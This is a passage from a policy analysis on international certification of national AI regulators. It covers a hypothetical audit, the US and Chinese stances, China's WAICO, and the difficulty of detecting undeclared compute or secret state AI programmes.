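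The auditors start with the regulator's legal powers, which on paper let it demand any company's model and block its release. They ask when it last used these powers, and officials show them two cases in which it stopped a release. They also notice that the regulator needs a minister's consent to enter a state laboratory and has never asked for it.

Next the auditors choose 30 of the 120 case files at random. Officials black out details of how the models work but leave the tests, the results and the reasons for each decision. If the regulator had approved ten of the 120 models without testing them, a random sample of 30 files would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten. The auditors find two files that contain only the developer's own report.

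The auditors then pick ten of the cleared models for retesting. The regulator's staff run the tests on their own computers while the auditors watch, so the weights never leave the building. Nine retests confirm the original results. The tenth model is recorded as solving 4 of 50 hacking tasks but solves 19 in the retest, because the original testers allowed one attempt per task and the auditors ask for ten. The regulator was honest, but its test was too weak. Retests go further than anything Trager and colleagues require, and a suspicious government might say they amount to direct access.

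Finally, the auditors interview the staff and ask them to find a hidden ability in a model. The staff find it, but a third of the team left in the past year for better-paid jobs at AI companies.

| What the auditors examine | Main weakness | Questions satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | No access to state laboratories without a minister's consent | 18 of 20 |
| Case files | Two clearances without independent tests | 17 of 20 |
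| Retests | Too few attempts at each task | 13 of 20 |
| Staff | Too many departures | 14 of 20 |

The regulator satisfies 62 of 80 questions, or 77.5%. If the pass mark were 75%, it would be certified even though it can't enter the places where a state-backed breach is most likely. As with China's pass marks for chatbots, a high overall score can obscure the most important failure. The certificate should therefore include some requirements that a regulator must meet whatever its total score, and the auditors should publish the limits of the regulator's access next to the score.

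Like published refusals, international certification could convince a rival that the regulator is strict. In the earlier worked example, a clearance would then raise the rival's belief in compliance to 86%. If the rival instead thought the regulator equally likely to be strict or to clear 95% of company breaches, a clearance would raise that belief to about 83%. Suspicion of a state-backed breach would stay at 10% or 11% in both cases.

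### Who would both sides accept as the certifier?

The American government opposes the idea in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump's remarks in Shenzhen about globalist regulation suggest that the government's position hasn't changed.

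Supporters can reply that the International AI Organization (IAIO) would leave regulation to national governments, and that it need not belong to the UN or rest on a treaty. Trager and colleagues point out that states set up even the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitors elections, without a treaty. The United States already bars foreign airlines when it finds that their governments supervise them poorly. American officials may answer that they accept this arrangement because the United States does the judging, and that the IAIO would judge the United States too.

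A more basic obstacle is that the United States has no federal AI regulator to certify. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading countries would soon have licensing systems or something close. But the American order of June 2026 expressly avoids a mandatory licence, so the United States would fail any serious audit of legal powers. China has compulsory filing, but it would fail on coverage because its tests leave out most of the red lines. Each country would have to pass new laws before it could get a certificate, and China might gain little from one if the United States kept its chip restrictions anyway.

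China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, and that WAICO is outside the UN system. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, but WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and the United States is not a member.

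WAICO seems an unlikely certifier. According to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*, Chinese officials presented it as a supplement to the UN that would respect national sovereignty and let each member develop AI to suit its own circumstances. That promise would make it awkward for WAICO to tell a member that its regulator isn't good enough. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua University's CISS, emphasises a stronger voice for developing countries and 5,000 training places, which are useful but have little to do with audits. Washington would also have little trust in a certificate from a body headquartered in Shanghai, just as Beijing would have little trust in one from the American-founded network of safety institutes.

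Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. They suggest reserving seats on the international body's board for the most advanced AI states, and starting with a small group of like-minded countries if a global body proves too difficult. A group of American allies could start quickly, but its certificates would do little to reassure Beijing. A temporary panel might be more realistic for the United States and China. Each government could propose auditors from third countries and strike out any it distrusted, and the panel would dissolve after reporting to both. The two governments would still have to agree on what the panel could see.

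### A programme with no case file

Even if the auditors in the hypothetical case had read all 120 files instead of 30, they would have learned nothing about a forbidden model in a military laboratory, because nobody had opened a file on it. Like the clearances it is meant to support, a certificate therefore provides no evidence about models that have no file.

Auditors could look for signs that the regulator's records are incomplete. Wasil and colleagues list ways to detect undeclared data centres from outside, including customs records, bank transactions, electricity use and satellite images. If the regulator had registered data centres with 300,000 advanced chips, but trade and factory records showed that the country had acquired 340,000, the other 40,000 would need an explanation. Trager and colleagues favour tracking who owns such chips, which would make the comparison easier. But a state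 could make chips at home in secret, use older ones, buy through shell companies or hide a data centre inside a power station. If a small team retrained an existing model on 300 undeclared chips, the discrepancy would be only 0.1% of the registered total and would probably look like a counting error.
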